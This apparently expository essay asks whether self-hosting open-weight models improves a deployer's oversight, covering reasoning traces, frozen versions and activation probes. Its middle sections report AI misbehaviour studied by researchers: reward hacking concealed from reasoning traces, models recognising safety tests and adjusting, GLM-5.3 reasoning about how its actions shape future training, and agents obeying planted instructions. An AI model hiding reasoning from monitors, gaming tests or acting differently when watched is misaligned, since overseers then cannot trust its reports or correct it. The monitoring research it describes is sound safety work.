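# Does Self-Hosting an Open-Weight Model Improve a Deployer's Oversight of It?

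## What changes when a deployer runs the model itself?

Given a prompt, a large language model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The software that runs the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights, the billions or even trillions of numbers that turn an input into an output. A company that trains a model can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or publish them for anyone to download and run, which makes the model "open-weight". An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most developers who publish weights hold back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models.

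A deployer is an organisation that puts a model to use, such as a hospital, a bank or a software company. It can rent a model from a provider, which runs it as a service, or it can self-host, which means downloading an open-weight model and running it on machines it controls. Until recently, self-hosting usually meant accepting a much weaker model. But in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it about three points behind the strongest closed model of the day, according to *Open weights, open questions*, an article in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery.

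Much of the interest in self-hosting comes from concerns about cost and privacy. Oversight is a separate concern, and means the deployer's ability to notice, understand and correct what a model, its users or its supplier does in the deployment. Self-hosting clearly changes who can see and do what, but it is much less clear whether it improves the deployer's oversight.

### One request, two routes

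Take a nurse who pastes a discharge letter into a hospital's assistant and asks for a version that the patient can understand.

Self-hosting changes what happens between the moment the hospital's application sends a prompt to the model and the moment it receives the answer. Whoever runs the model, the application handles the nurse's request first and the answer last, before the nurse reads it. It identifies the logged-in nurse, adds standing instructions, and can remove the patient's name and save the whole prompt. A hospital that rents its model can therefore log, filter and block all the text that goes in and comes out. That access is enough for black-box tools, which work from inputs and outputs alone.

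If the hospital rents access to a model, its application sends each prompt through an API, an interface that lets one program call another, and the provider checks which account is calling. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists what the provider can do at this point, including identifying its customers, watching for misuse and enforcing rules of acceptable use. Many providers also run a filter that blocks harmful prompts. The hospital will notice a refusal, but it generally cannot see how the filter reached that decision or how close other prompts came to being blocked.

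The inference engine, the software that serves the model, then splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through the model's layers. Each layer produces activations, the intermediate numbers the model uses to compute its next token. Many current models write a reasoning trace in ordinary language before the answer, and it can be much longer than the answer. The provider's engineers can record all of this, stop it partway through or substitute a different version of the model. The hospital gets the finished text, and often only a summary of the reasoning or none at all. Another filter may check the answer before the hospital receives it, and the provider can log the exchange and compare it with traffic from its other customers.

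If the hospital runs the model itself, the prompt need not leave its control. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a note for companies by the law firm Cooley, counts this as a principal advantage of open-weight models. The hospital's staff operate the inference engine, such as the widely used open-source vLLM, and can do everything with the model that the provider's engineers could. They can save activations, read the whole reasoning trace, stop an answer mid-sentence, keep one exact version for years, or change the weights through fine-tuning, which is further training on their own examples.

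The hospital also takes on work that a hosted provider would otherwise do. The model's inputs and outputs go unfiltered unless the hospital installs filters, and nobody outside the hospital monitors the traffic. ComplexDiscovery describes a similar tradeoff, in which self-hosting reduces the risk from transferring data but makes the deployer responsible for patching, monitoring and incident response. Cooley warns that self-hosters may also lack the indemnities that come with many hosted services, both for copyright claims and for harmful, inaccurate or discriminatory outputs. If the simplified letter tells a patient to take the wrong dose, the hospital may have no supplier to share the liability and no supplier's engineers to call for help.

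### The arrangements in between

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses "self-hosting" for models on an organisation's own hardware and on rented cloud machines. The term depends on who operates the model, so a hospital that runs a model on rented bare machines is still self-hosting. Under managed hosting, another company operates the model, on machines either reserved for one customer or shared by many.

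| | Closed model from its provider | Open-weight model under managed hosting | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider only | Host runs a copy; deployer can download its own | Deployer |
| Activations | Provider only | Host, unless it agrees to share them | Deployer, if it sets up the engine to save them |
| Reasoning trace | Provider; deployer often gets a summary or nothing | Host, which can pass it on in full | Deployer, in full |
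| Logs | Provider logs requests; deployer logs what its own application sends and receives | Host logs requests; deployer logs what its own application sends and receives | Deployer only, if it keeps any |
| Abuse detection | Provider, across all its customers | Host, if it runs any | Deployer, if it builds any |
| Updates | Provider decides when to change, repair or withdraw the model | Host decides which version to serve | Deployer decides, and has to find out that an update exists |

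Many entries in the right-hand column are conditional because a self-hoster starts with the model files and has to add its own safeguards. A provider's safeguards come with the service, whether or not the customer has thought about them.

A hospital that moves from a closed service to its own servers changes both the operator and the model, because it cannot take the closed model with it. If its assistant then behaves better or worse, the new model may fully explain the change. Comparing the same open-weight model run by an outside host and by the hospital would better isolate the effect of self-hosting, but arguments about self-hosting seldom make this comparison.

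### Three things to oversee

"Oversight of the model" runs together three objects, and self-hosting does not affect them equally.

Self-hosting adds the most new material for overseeing the model's behaviour. The assistant may invent a dose, leave out a warning, or obey an instruction hidden in the discharge letter. To help catch such failures, the deployer gains the full reasoning trace and the activations. It can use the activations to train probes, small classifiers that each detect one property, such as a planted instruction.

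A deployer also has to oversee how people use the model. At a hospital, for example, an employee may use the assistant to draft a fraudulent prescription, or a thief may log in with a stolen password. The hospital knows details such as the user's name, role and working hours, which a provider does not, but it knows them whether or not it hosts the model. Self-hosting therefore adds little to what the hospital can learn about its users, and the hospital loses the provider's knowledge of what similar misuse looked like at other customers.

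Finally, a deployer that runs the model itself no longer automatically receives the supplier's changes to it. Casper and colleagues give two examples from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Users received both the faulty update and the fix without having to do anything. OpenAI could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, because it cannot change copies already on other people's machines.

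Local hosting guarantees the same version for as long as the deployer wants it, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, so no supplier can alter the hospital's assistant overnight. But it also makes repairs harder to deliver. Bengio and colleagues observe that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Somebody may still have modified or repackaged the weights before the deployer downloaded them, and safeguards that the original developer added may be missing, as Markovic (2026) reports in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, citing a joint paper by Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA.

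### Why access is not yet oversight

The entries under "deployer" in the table are kinds of access that a self-hoster has. This access can help a self-hoster oversee the model, but having more of it doesn't by itself mean better oversight.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) defines a person's oversight of an AI system as effective if and only if four conditions hold. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) explains them in plain terms. The person needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the system and the consequences of intervening; causal power, the ability to intervene in what the system does or produces; self-control, command over their own actions, which a threat from someone else can undermine; and fitting intentions, the motivation to do the job properly. Someone with perfect information and a working off-switch is therefore not an effective overseer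 if they lack the motivation to use it.

Self-hosting affects two of the four conditions for oversight. It considerably widens the deployer's causal power, since the deployer can now alter or stop any part of the process. It also makes more epistemic access possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a deployer can record a model's activations without understanding them. It does nothing for self-control or intentions.

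Suppose the hospital has trained a probe to detect planted instructions. The probe helps the nurse's patient only if the engine sends it the activations for every request, someone has checked how often it is wrong and can therefore interpret its score, and that person has the authority to hold back an answer or switch off a popular tool at any hour. If any of these conditions is missing, the letter goes out as it would have without the probe. A hospital that rents its model may well oversee its assistant better than a self-hosting one that never looks at its records, provided the renting hospital's staff read a sample of the text logs each morning and are free to suspend the service.

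Solaiman and colleagues draw a related distinction between what a developer makes available and what others can use, and the most obvious barrier to use is cost. They estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model from 2024, needs at least eight NVIDIA H100 processors if the deployer stores its weights at reduced precision, an upfront cost of at least $200,000. At the original precision, the processors alone cost $300,000 or more. The deployer must also pay for servers, electricity and staff. Kimi K3 is far bigger, with files of about 1.56 terabytes, so a deployer would need about twenty H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, just to hold them. After paying to run the model, a deployer may have little money left to monitor it.

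The amount of oversight needed depends on how the model is used. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* acknowledges that its conditions for effective oversight contain vague words such as "sufficient", and that the same oversight might be effective in one context and not in another. A tool that tidies meeting notes needs less oversight than one that rewrites discharge letters.

### Where the parties stand

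The merits of open weights became a subject of public dispute in the summer of 2026. Kimi K3 had alarmed the American industry, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese laboratories, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, a group of companies led by NVIDIA asked the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Their letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), started with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google.

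Its signatories make two claims that bear on oversight. The first is that open weights let organisations keep hold of their data, "evaluate and adapt models to their own needs", and avoid dependence on one supplier. The second is that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas a broad community can examine open ones, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards. The signatories also admit "real and distinct risks", chiefly that the developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

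Unlike the claim about control, the claim about inspection is mostly not about deployers. If university researchers find a flaw in an open-weight model, every deployer of that model can benefit, including those who use managed hosting. The possibility of outside inspection is therefore a good reason to choose an open-weight model, but a weaker reason to self-host it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, replied three days later on the company's website. He denied ever seeking a ban, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and agreed that open weights give customers greater control. But he disagreed about the safety of open-weight models, writing that it is "very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their usage" and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He rejected the claim that openness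 necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wanted mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question.

*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, credits open-weight models with more transparency and wider testing but says that their external safeguards are easy to remove. A company that keeps its weights closed can surround the model with content filters and control every point of access, while anyone who holds the weights can trivially disable such safeguards. The institute still considers them worth shipping with open-weight models because they protect against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and other developers can build them into products.

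Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. ComplexDiscovery notes that NVIDIA sells the hardware on which self-hosted models run. Axios, in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), described Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, and as alone in defending a closed-model business on which Google and OpenAI also depend.

The two camps also have different people in mind. Amodei and the institute worry mainly about strangers who download a model to do harm, and Amodei says outright that such people are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A hospital that can remove its own filter poses little threat. Their argument does establish a narrower point that matters more in the hospital's daily use. Once the weights are on its servers, no one upstream is filtering or monitoring on its behalf.

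Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both signed the letter, say much the same in a paper that Scovetta (2026) announced for Microsoft in October, in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. In a passage that Markovic quotes, they write, "Weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk." They say the risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it. The paper sorts the dangers into five categories, from cybersecurity to bias, and 30 narrower types, and open and closed models can share many of them. The models differ in who supplies the controls. Closed models frequently come with guardrails and security monitoring, while open-weight models often come as bare files, so the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". The hospital therefore has to work out which of the provider's jobs it will now do itself and which of its staff know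 how to do them.

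## Are raw reasoning traces and a fixed model version worth having?

A self-hoster can use raw reasoning traces and a fixed model version without knowing how to interpret activations. Anyone on the hospital's staff can read a trace, and keeping a model version mostly means storing a folder of files. Far more deployers can therefore use these than can use probes.

### What providers show of a model's reasoning

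The three largest closed-model providers all withhold raw reasoning traces, also called chains of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, states that "no display setting returns the raw chain of thought". Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes. Unless they do, recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return an empty field. Customers pay for the hidden tokens either way, and several of these models may refuse prompts that try to elicit the reasoning in the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models replaced it with a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*.

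OpenAI also hides its models' reasoning tokens. The customer learns how many there were and can receive an encrypted copy, which it can send back with the next request but cannot read. OpenAI and Google both offer summaries of the reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes the company's summaries as condensed versions of the model's "raw thoughts". The Japanese guide, Google's *Gemini の思考*, warns developers that a summary may be empty or missing and that their code should allow for it.

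A self-hoster, by contrast, can save the whole trace. OpenAI's hosted models return only summaries of their reasoning, while gpt-oss, its open-weight family, gives full access. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks why the API has a field for raw reasoning, and the field turned out to be for gpt-oss.

A managed host can pass on the same raw reasoning traces, so a hospital that wants them needs an open-weight model but doesn't strictly need its own servers.

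### How a trace monitor works

Reading traces by hand soon becomes impossible. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. If the hospital's assistant rewrites 1,000 discharge letters a day and generates 5,000 reasoning tokens for each, it produces five million a day, roughly the length of forty novels.

The usual solution is to have another model read the traces. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement for AI agents, in which one frontier model reviews both the actions another takes and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. The hospital could build a simple version by having its application save the prompt, trace and answer of each request and send all three to a second model. The application would also send a description of what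 to look for, such as a fact that the original letter does not contain or an instruction that came from the letter rather than the nurse. The second model returns a score, and the application holds back any answer that scores above a chosen threshold until a person has looked at it. To choose the threshold, staff need a set of past cases they have already judged, so that they can count the misses and false alarms at each setting.

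Suppose a discharge letter names a blood thinner but omits the dose, and the assistant adds one when simplifying the letter. A filter that checks only the finished text may miss the addition because the letter reads smoothly. But the trace may contain a sentence that shows the dose was missing and the assistant chose the usual one. A monitor can flag that sentence before the letter reaches the patient.

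Raw reasoning traces help a deployer catch bad behavior only if the model writes down the reasoning that reveals it. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

### How often the trace leaves out what matters

One way to test a trace is to influence the model's answer and see whether the trace mentions the influence. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the trace mentioned it. Traces from DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, mentioned the hint in 39% of these cases, and those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet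 did so in 25%.

Both models date from early 2025. A model can easily use a hint without writing about it, but it has to write out the steps of a long calculation that it cannot do internally. Traces should therefore be more informative on hard tasks than these percentages suggest, though rewriting a discharge letter may not be hard in this sense.

Training can make a trace less informative. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for outputs that pass some check, and the model may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes what happens when training also puts pressure on the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while hacking-related words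 in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without that pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This makes it much more likely that the pressure, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the model mention hacks less. Google analysed a small run that didn't feed into any production model, so the percentages don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. But they do show that a monitor relying on the model to admit to a hack could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start and 64% at the end, and that the traces would have looked cleaner while the behaviour got worse.

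A hospital that downloads a model inherits any effects training had on its reasoning traces, and the weight files contain no record of them. Unless the developer discloses a training mistake that affected the traces, the hospital has no simple way to find out. Customers of a closed model may not hear of it either, although the provider's own engineers have the training records. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that a 2025 position paper asked developers to evaluate and report how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file this information with the AI Office, the EU's regulator, but the filing does not give deployers access to it.

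Several developers and testers expect traces to become less useful. Constantin says researchers had reported that OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), presents work with colleagues on two warning signs: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. They found that the first ability improves with better text prediction after initial training and with some architecture changes, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. They call both measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. AISI's pre-release testing also indicates that several properties that make models monitorable are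 weakening.

These results come mostly from closed frontier models. But the causes that Pachocki and colleagues identify are ordinary parts of training, and developers of open-weight models have no obvious way to avoid them while catching up. A hospital that builds its safeguards around traces should expect to retest those safeguards with each new model.

### What outsiders have learned from open traces

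Even unreliable traces sometimes contain things that nobody was looking for. The safety organisation Apollo Research found an example in transcripts from standard behavioural tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model occasionally reasons that its outputs might become training data and so shape future models, although the tests mentioned neither training nor future models. In some cases it reasons that a misaligned action now could make similar actions more likely later, and takes this into account in deciding what to do.

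Højmark and Newman call this "update-aware reasoning". It worries them because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its goals intact and pursue them afterwards. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted. Their best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, in which the model learned to think at length about what would earn a reward. They urge developers who find such reasoning during training to disclose it.

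The finding shows that people outside Zhipu could discover an unexpected pattern of reasoning by reading the raw reasoning traces. With a closed model, they would have had to hope that a summary included the pattern, or ask the provider for special access. The finding doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is dangerous to use in a hospital, and "occasionally" doesn't establish how often the pattern occurs.

A deployer can use traces in a similar way when choosing a model. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes how Neo Research put several Chinese models through fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. On a measure of whether a model recognised the test and adjusted its responses, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%. V4 Pro's trace showed that it had recognised the scenario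 as a fictional test of its alignment, which could not be inferred from its low score alone. If the hospital's trial prompts produce traces full of remarks about being tested, its staff should put less weight on the good behaviour that follows.

Raw reasoning is sometimes hard to interpret. Late in one course of reinforcement learning at OpenAI, a model's reasoning became so elaborate in some scenarios that the company's own researchers struggled to answer straightforward questions about it, such as whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation. A hospital's IT department is unlikely to interpret such reasoning any better.

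Traces are therefore better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If the assistant writes that it is guessing a dose, the hospital has a strong reason to stop the letter, however reliable traces are in general. If it writes nothing suspicious, the hospital has learned little and still has to check the letter. Raw traces are well worth saving for the problems they do reveal, particularly since the model produces them anyway, but it would be a mistake to drop a check on the answers because the traces look clean.

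### When a hosted model changes

A monitor tuned on one version of a model may perform differently on the next. The prompt and the tests may too, and the staff's sense of what the tool gets wrong may no longer hold. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how well customers can tell that a version has changed. It defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour without a matching public disclosure. The change need not involve the weights, since a new filter or revised standing instructions can also alter the answers.

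One person scored nine companies that sell access to their own models, using public documents and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions about version names, changelogs, retirement policies and related matters. A co-author then audited the evidence. Scores averaged 16.4 out of 37 and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. All nine companies put a version or date in their model names, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently pointed to. Eight kept a changelog, but fewer than half used it to describe changes in the behaviour of existing models, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety.

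None of the nine companies gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, so a low score means that a customer would have trouble finding out whether a company had secretly changed its model. It doesn't prove that the company makes such changes.

DeepSeek's API shows how much can change behind one name. Customers have been able to request "deepseek-chat" since May 2024, and over nineteen months the company updated the model behind that name through ten documented releases. An attentive customer could follow the changes in DeepSeek's release notes. A hospital that had set up its assistant in 2024 and never read the notes would have received answers from a series of different models without changing its code. A self-hoster could have kept using V2.5, one of the early versions,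 because DeepSeek had published its weights.

Open weights don't guarantee a deployer a fixed model version if somebody else runs them. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq, a hosting company, automatically redirects requests for older Llama models to newer variants. Of the seven hosts in their sample, only Together AI disclosed the numerical precision at which it served each model. Together AI ran gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format, but Groq's customers could not look up which format Groq used for the same weights.

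A change to the service around a model can damage oversight just as badly. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that one of the three settings for reasoning summaries had started to return nothing. A reply confirmed the fault on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the other two settings still worked. A monitor that relied on those summaries would have kept running with no input, and its operators might have taken the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

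### What frozen weights allow

If a patient complains in November about a letter from June, a self-hosting hospital can load the June model and run the request again. It can then change one thing at a time, perhaps removing a sentence from the original letter or a line from the standing instructions, until the error disappears. To do this, it must have saved the weights, the complete prompt, including anything the application added, and the settings the engine used to choose each token.

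Frozen weights also make regression tests more informative. In these tests, a team reruns a fixed set of past cases after every change to check that nothing has broken. *Teaching a language model to stop thinking out loud* (2026) gives an example from Giga, which builds an AI assistant on GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight Zhipu model. Giga ran the model in a mode without separate reasoning, and in about 1% of conversations, bits of reasoning leaked into the assistant's replies to users. Changing the prompt fixed the known cases, but new ones kept appearing. So the team fine-tuned a small add-on to the weights and replayed 44,986 assistant responses from real conversations. The original model leaked reasoning 111 times, and the modified one never did. Giga is reporting on its own fix, but a customer of a closed model could not have made that repair and would have had to trust the provider not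 to change the model after testing.

A fixed model version also helps with comparisons over months. If complaints double between June and November and the weights have not changed, the hospital can rule out a new model and look at the letters, the prompts, the staff or the serving software. It can also apply tests that did not exist when it chose the model. Cheng points out that nobody knew at release that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control its own reasoning text, because the benchmark for it came later. A self-hoster can run such a benchmark on the exact version in use when an incident happened, even years after newer models have replaced it.

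The obvious cost is that a frozen model also keeps its faults until someone repairs them.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

The same model files can produce different text from the same prompt. Engines normally pick each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. A deployer can remove that randomness by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the engine always pick the most likely token, or can repeat the same random choices by fixing a "seed". Even then, the arithmetic introduces small differences.

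Computers round the results of additions, so the order of adding matters. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A language model performs billions of such operations for every token. To save time, the engine processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds the numbers. The resulting differences are tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one is chosen. The model then generates every later token from a different preceding text. An investigator who reruns a request on an idle server may therefore get a different letter from the one the assistant wrote when the server was busy.

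Engine updates that bring new arithmetic routines have similar effects. Updates may also change default settings or the template that turns a conversation into the single stream of text the model reads. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, goes further because it changes the weights themselves. A hospital that compresses its model from 16 bits per weight to four has in effect adopted a new version and should rerun its tests, even though the folder name is the same.

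The hospital can partly solve this by archiving the engine, its settings and the compressed weights together and, if the engine offers it, using a slower mode that keeps the order of additions constant. But a frozen engine gets no security fixes, so the archived copy belongs on an isolated machine and not in daily service. Most investigations don't need an exact replay. If staff run the June request 200 times and the wrong dose appears in six of the letters, they learn that the error recurs about 3% of the time, which is more useful than reproducing one letter word for word.

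### Do dated snapshots give the same thing?

A hospital that rents its model may also be able to keep the version fixed. Many providers let customers request a dated snapshot, a version meant to stay the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of the nine companies documented this option. Anthropic's documentation has treated its model identifiers as fixed versions since the Claude 4.6 generation. If the provider does leave the snapshot unchanged, it offers most of the benefits of frozen weights for regression tests and comparisons over a few months, and the hospital doesn't have to host the model itself.

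The snapshot covers less of the system, however. The provider may still change the filters or hidden instructions around it, and the customer must trust the provider about what the snapshot's name refers to. Abraham and Bucknall point out that setting the temperature to zero or fixing a seed does not help, because these controls reduce variation within a version but do not guarantee that the provider will keep that version in place. One host in their sample, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from the files, and keeps old versions available. A customer that records the code can later verify that it is getting the same files. A hosted service can therefore offer a verifiable version, but none of the other companies in the study did.

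Providers also retire snapshots. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. After that, customers had no planned source for the model. Providers schedule retirements to suit their own business, but a complaint about a discharge letter can arrive years after the letter was written. By then, a hospital that rented its model will have the letter and its logs but may no longer be able to run the model that wrote the letter.

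## Can a deployer turn activations into a working monitor?

Unlike a reasoning trace, activations are long lists of unlabelled numbers, so a deployer has to train a probe to learn anything from them. The probe is simple, but gathering examples, getting the activations out of the inference engine and handling the alerts take much more work.

### How a probe computes its score

As the model reads a letter, it keeps a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the numbers come to reflect the surrounding text as well as the token. The engine can copy the vector after any layer, and researchers usually call the copy h. In Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, h contains 4,096 numbers.

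A linear probe has one weight for each number in h, and these weights form a second vector, w. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, b:

z = w·h + b

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose h had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. Then z = 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, and the score is about 0.73.

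Training finds w and b from labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. The training program scores each example, measures the error and adjusts w and b to reduce it. The error is usually the negative logarithm of the score that the probe gave to the correct label. If a letter contains a planted instruction, a score of 0.73 gives an error of 0.31 and a score of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most to the error.

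In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) use an even simpler method to get w. They average the activations of ten texts that comply with a rule, average those of ten that violate it, and take the difference between the two averages.

### Choosing the examples, layer and threshold

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (August 2026) trained probes for a task close to the hospital's. They ran AI agents through AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tool-use tasks, and hid instructions in some of the tool results. Because they planted the attacks themselves, they knew the right label for every example. The hospital could create labeled examples the same way, by hiding instructions in copies of old letters.

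An example counted as positive if the latest tool result contained an attack, whether or not the model obeyed it. The probes therefore detect exposure to an attack. A hospital that wants to know whether its assistant is about to obey one would need different labels.

The best layer varies from model to model. Dong and colleagues found the strongest signal at layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B and at layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. The usual approach is to train a probe for every layer and compare the probes on examples set aside for that purpose. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns against choosing the layer on the same examples that produce the final result, because the best score will be partly due to luck. Dong and colleagues reported the layer that scored best on their hardest test, so their main figures are probably a little high.

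A probe gives one score per token, and the deployer has to combine these scores into a verdict on the whole letter. Suppose a planted instruction takes up 20 tokens of a 5,000-token letter. If those 20 tokens each have z = 6 and the rest have z = −2, the average is −1.97, which gives a final score of 0.12, and the monitor misses the attack. Taking the maximum instead gives a score above 0.99, but then a single odd token can set off an alarm. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise between the two, averaging the scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and taking the highest average. Dong and colleagues avoided the problem by reading only one token, at the point where the model is about to respond.

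Finally, the deployer picks an alert threshold, as with a trace monitor. A lower threshold raises recall, the share of real cases that the probe catches, but also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold on a separate set of examples by minimising a weighted sum of missed cases and false positives, with the most weight on false positives. A threshold chosen on one kind of text rarely suits another. When Sadhu and colleagues reused a threshold set on other data, the false positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%.

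### How well probes detect planted instructions

Dong and colleagues tested eight open-weight models, from a version of Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters to Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979 on tasks, attacks and standing instructions that were all absent from the training data.

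A probe for Qwen3-8B trained on only 256 examples reached 0.909 on the same test. Probes trained in English also worked on a Chinese version of the benchmark. When another model rewrote the planted instructions until they succeeded, the probes for the two models tested still scored 0.999 and 0.992.

The models often obeyed planted instructions even when the probe could detect those instructions in their activations. Whenever the probe's score was high, Dong and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a short reminder about injected instructions. On difficult tasks, this cut the success rate of attacks on Qwen3.5-27B from 34.6% to zero, and on Qwen3-8B from 47.2% to 2.9%. A self-hoster can do this because it controls both the activations and the beginning of the reasoning.

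These results are impressive, but AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples, not how many false alarms it will raise. About a quarter of the examples in the hardest test for GLM-5.2 contained an attack, whereas attacks might be thousands of times rarer in a hospital's letters.

### Getting activations out of the engine

Inference engines are built for speed, and they normally overwrite activations as soon as the next layer has used them. To avoid waiting for instructions from the main processor, an engine such as vLLM records the model's sequence of operations once, as a "CUDA graph", and has the graphics processor replay it. Ordinary code for reading activations can't run inside the replay, so many research tools switch the recording off. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) found that when two such tools modified a single layer, the average delay between tokens rose by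 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens. FlashAttention, a standard speed-up, discards the attention scores, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, without ever writing them to the graphics processor's main memory.

Activations also take up a lot of storage. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, calculates that four layers of Qwen3-8B produce 268 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. If the hospital saved that much for each of 1,000 letters, it would need 268 gigabytes a day. vLLM has had a built-in way to save activations since version 0.18, but its developers made it mainly for training other models. According to Schmitt-Ulms, this feature writes to disk and covers only the prompt, so a hospital could use it to collect training examples but not to monitor an answer as the model writes it.

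IBM released a more flexible plug-in, vLLM Hook, in March 2026. A configuration file lists the layers and tokens to capture, a "worker" copies them while the model runs, and an "analyzer" computes a score. The *vLLM Hook* repository describes the plug-in as model-agnostic and provides an example configuration for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B. But each configuration is specific to one model and one task, and the deployer has to find the right layers first.

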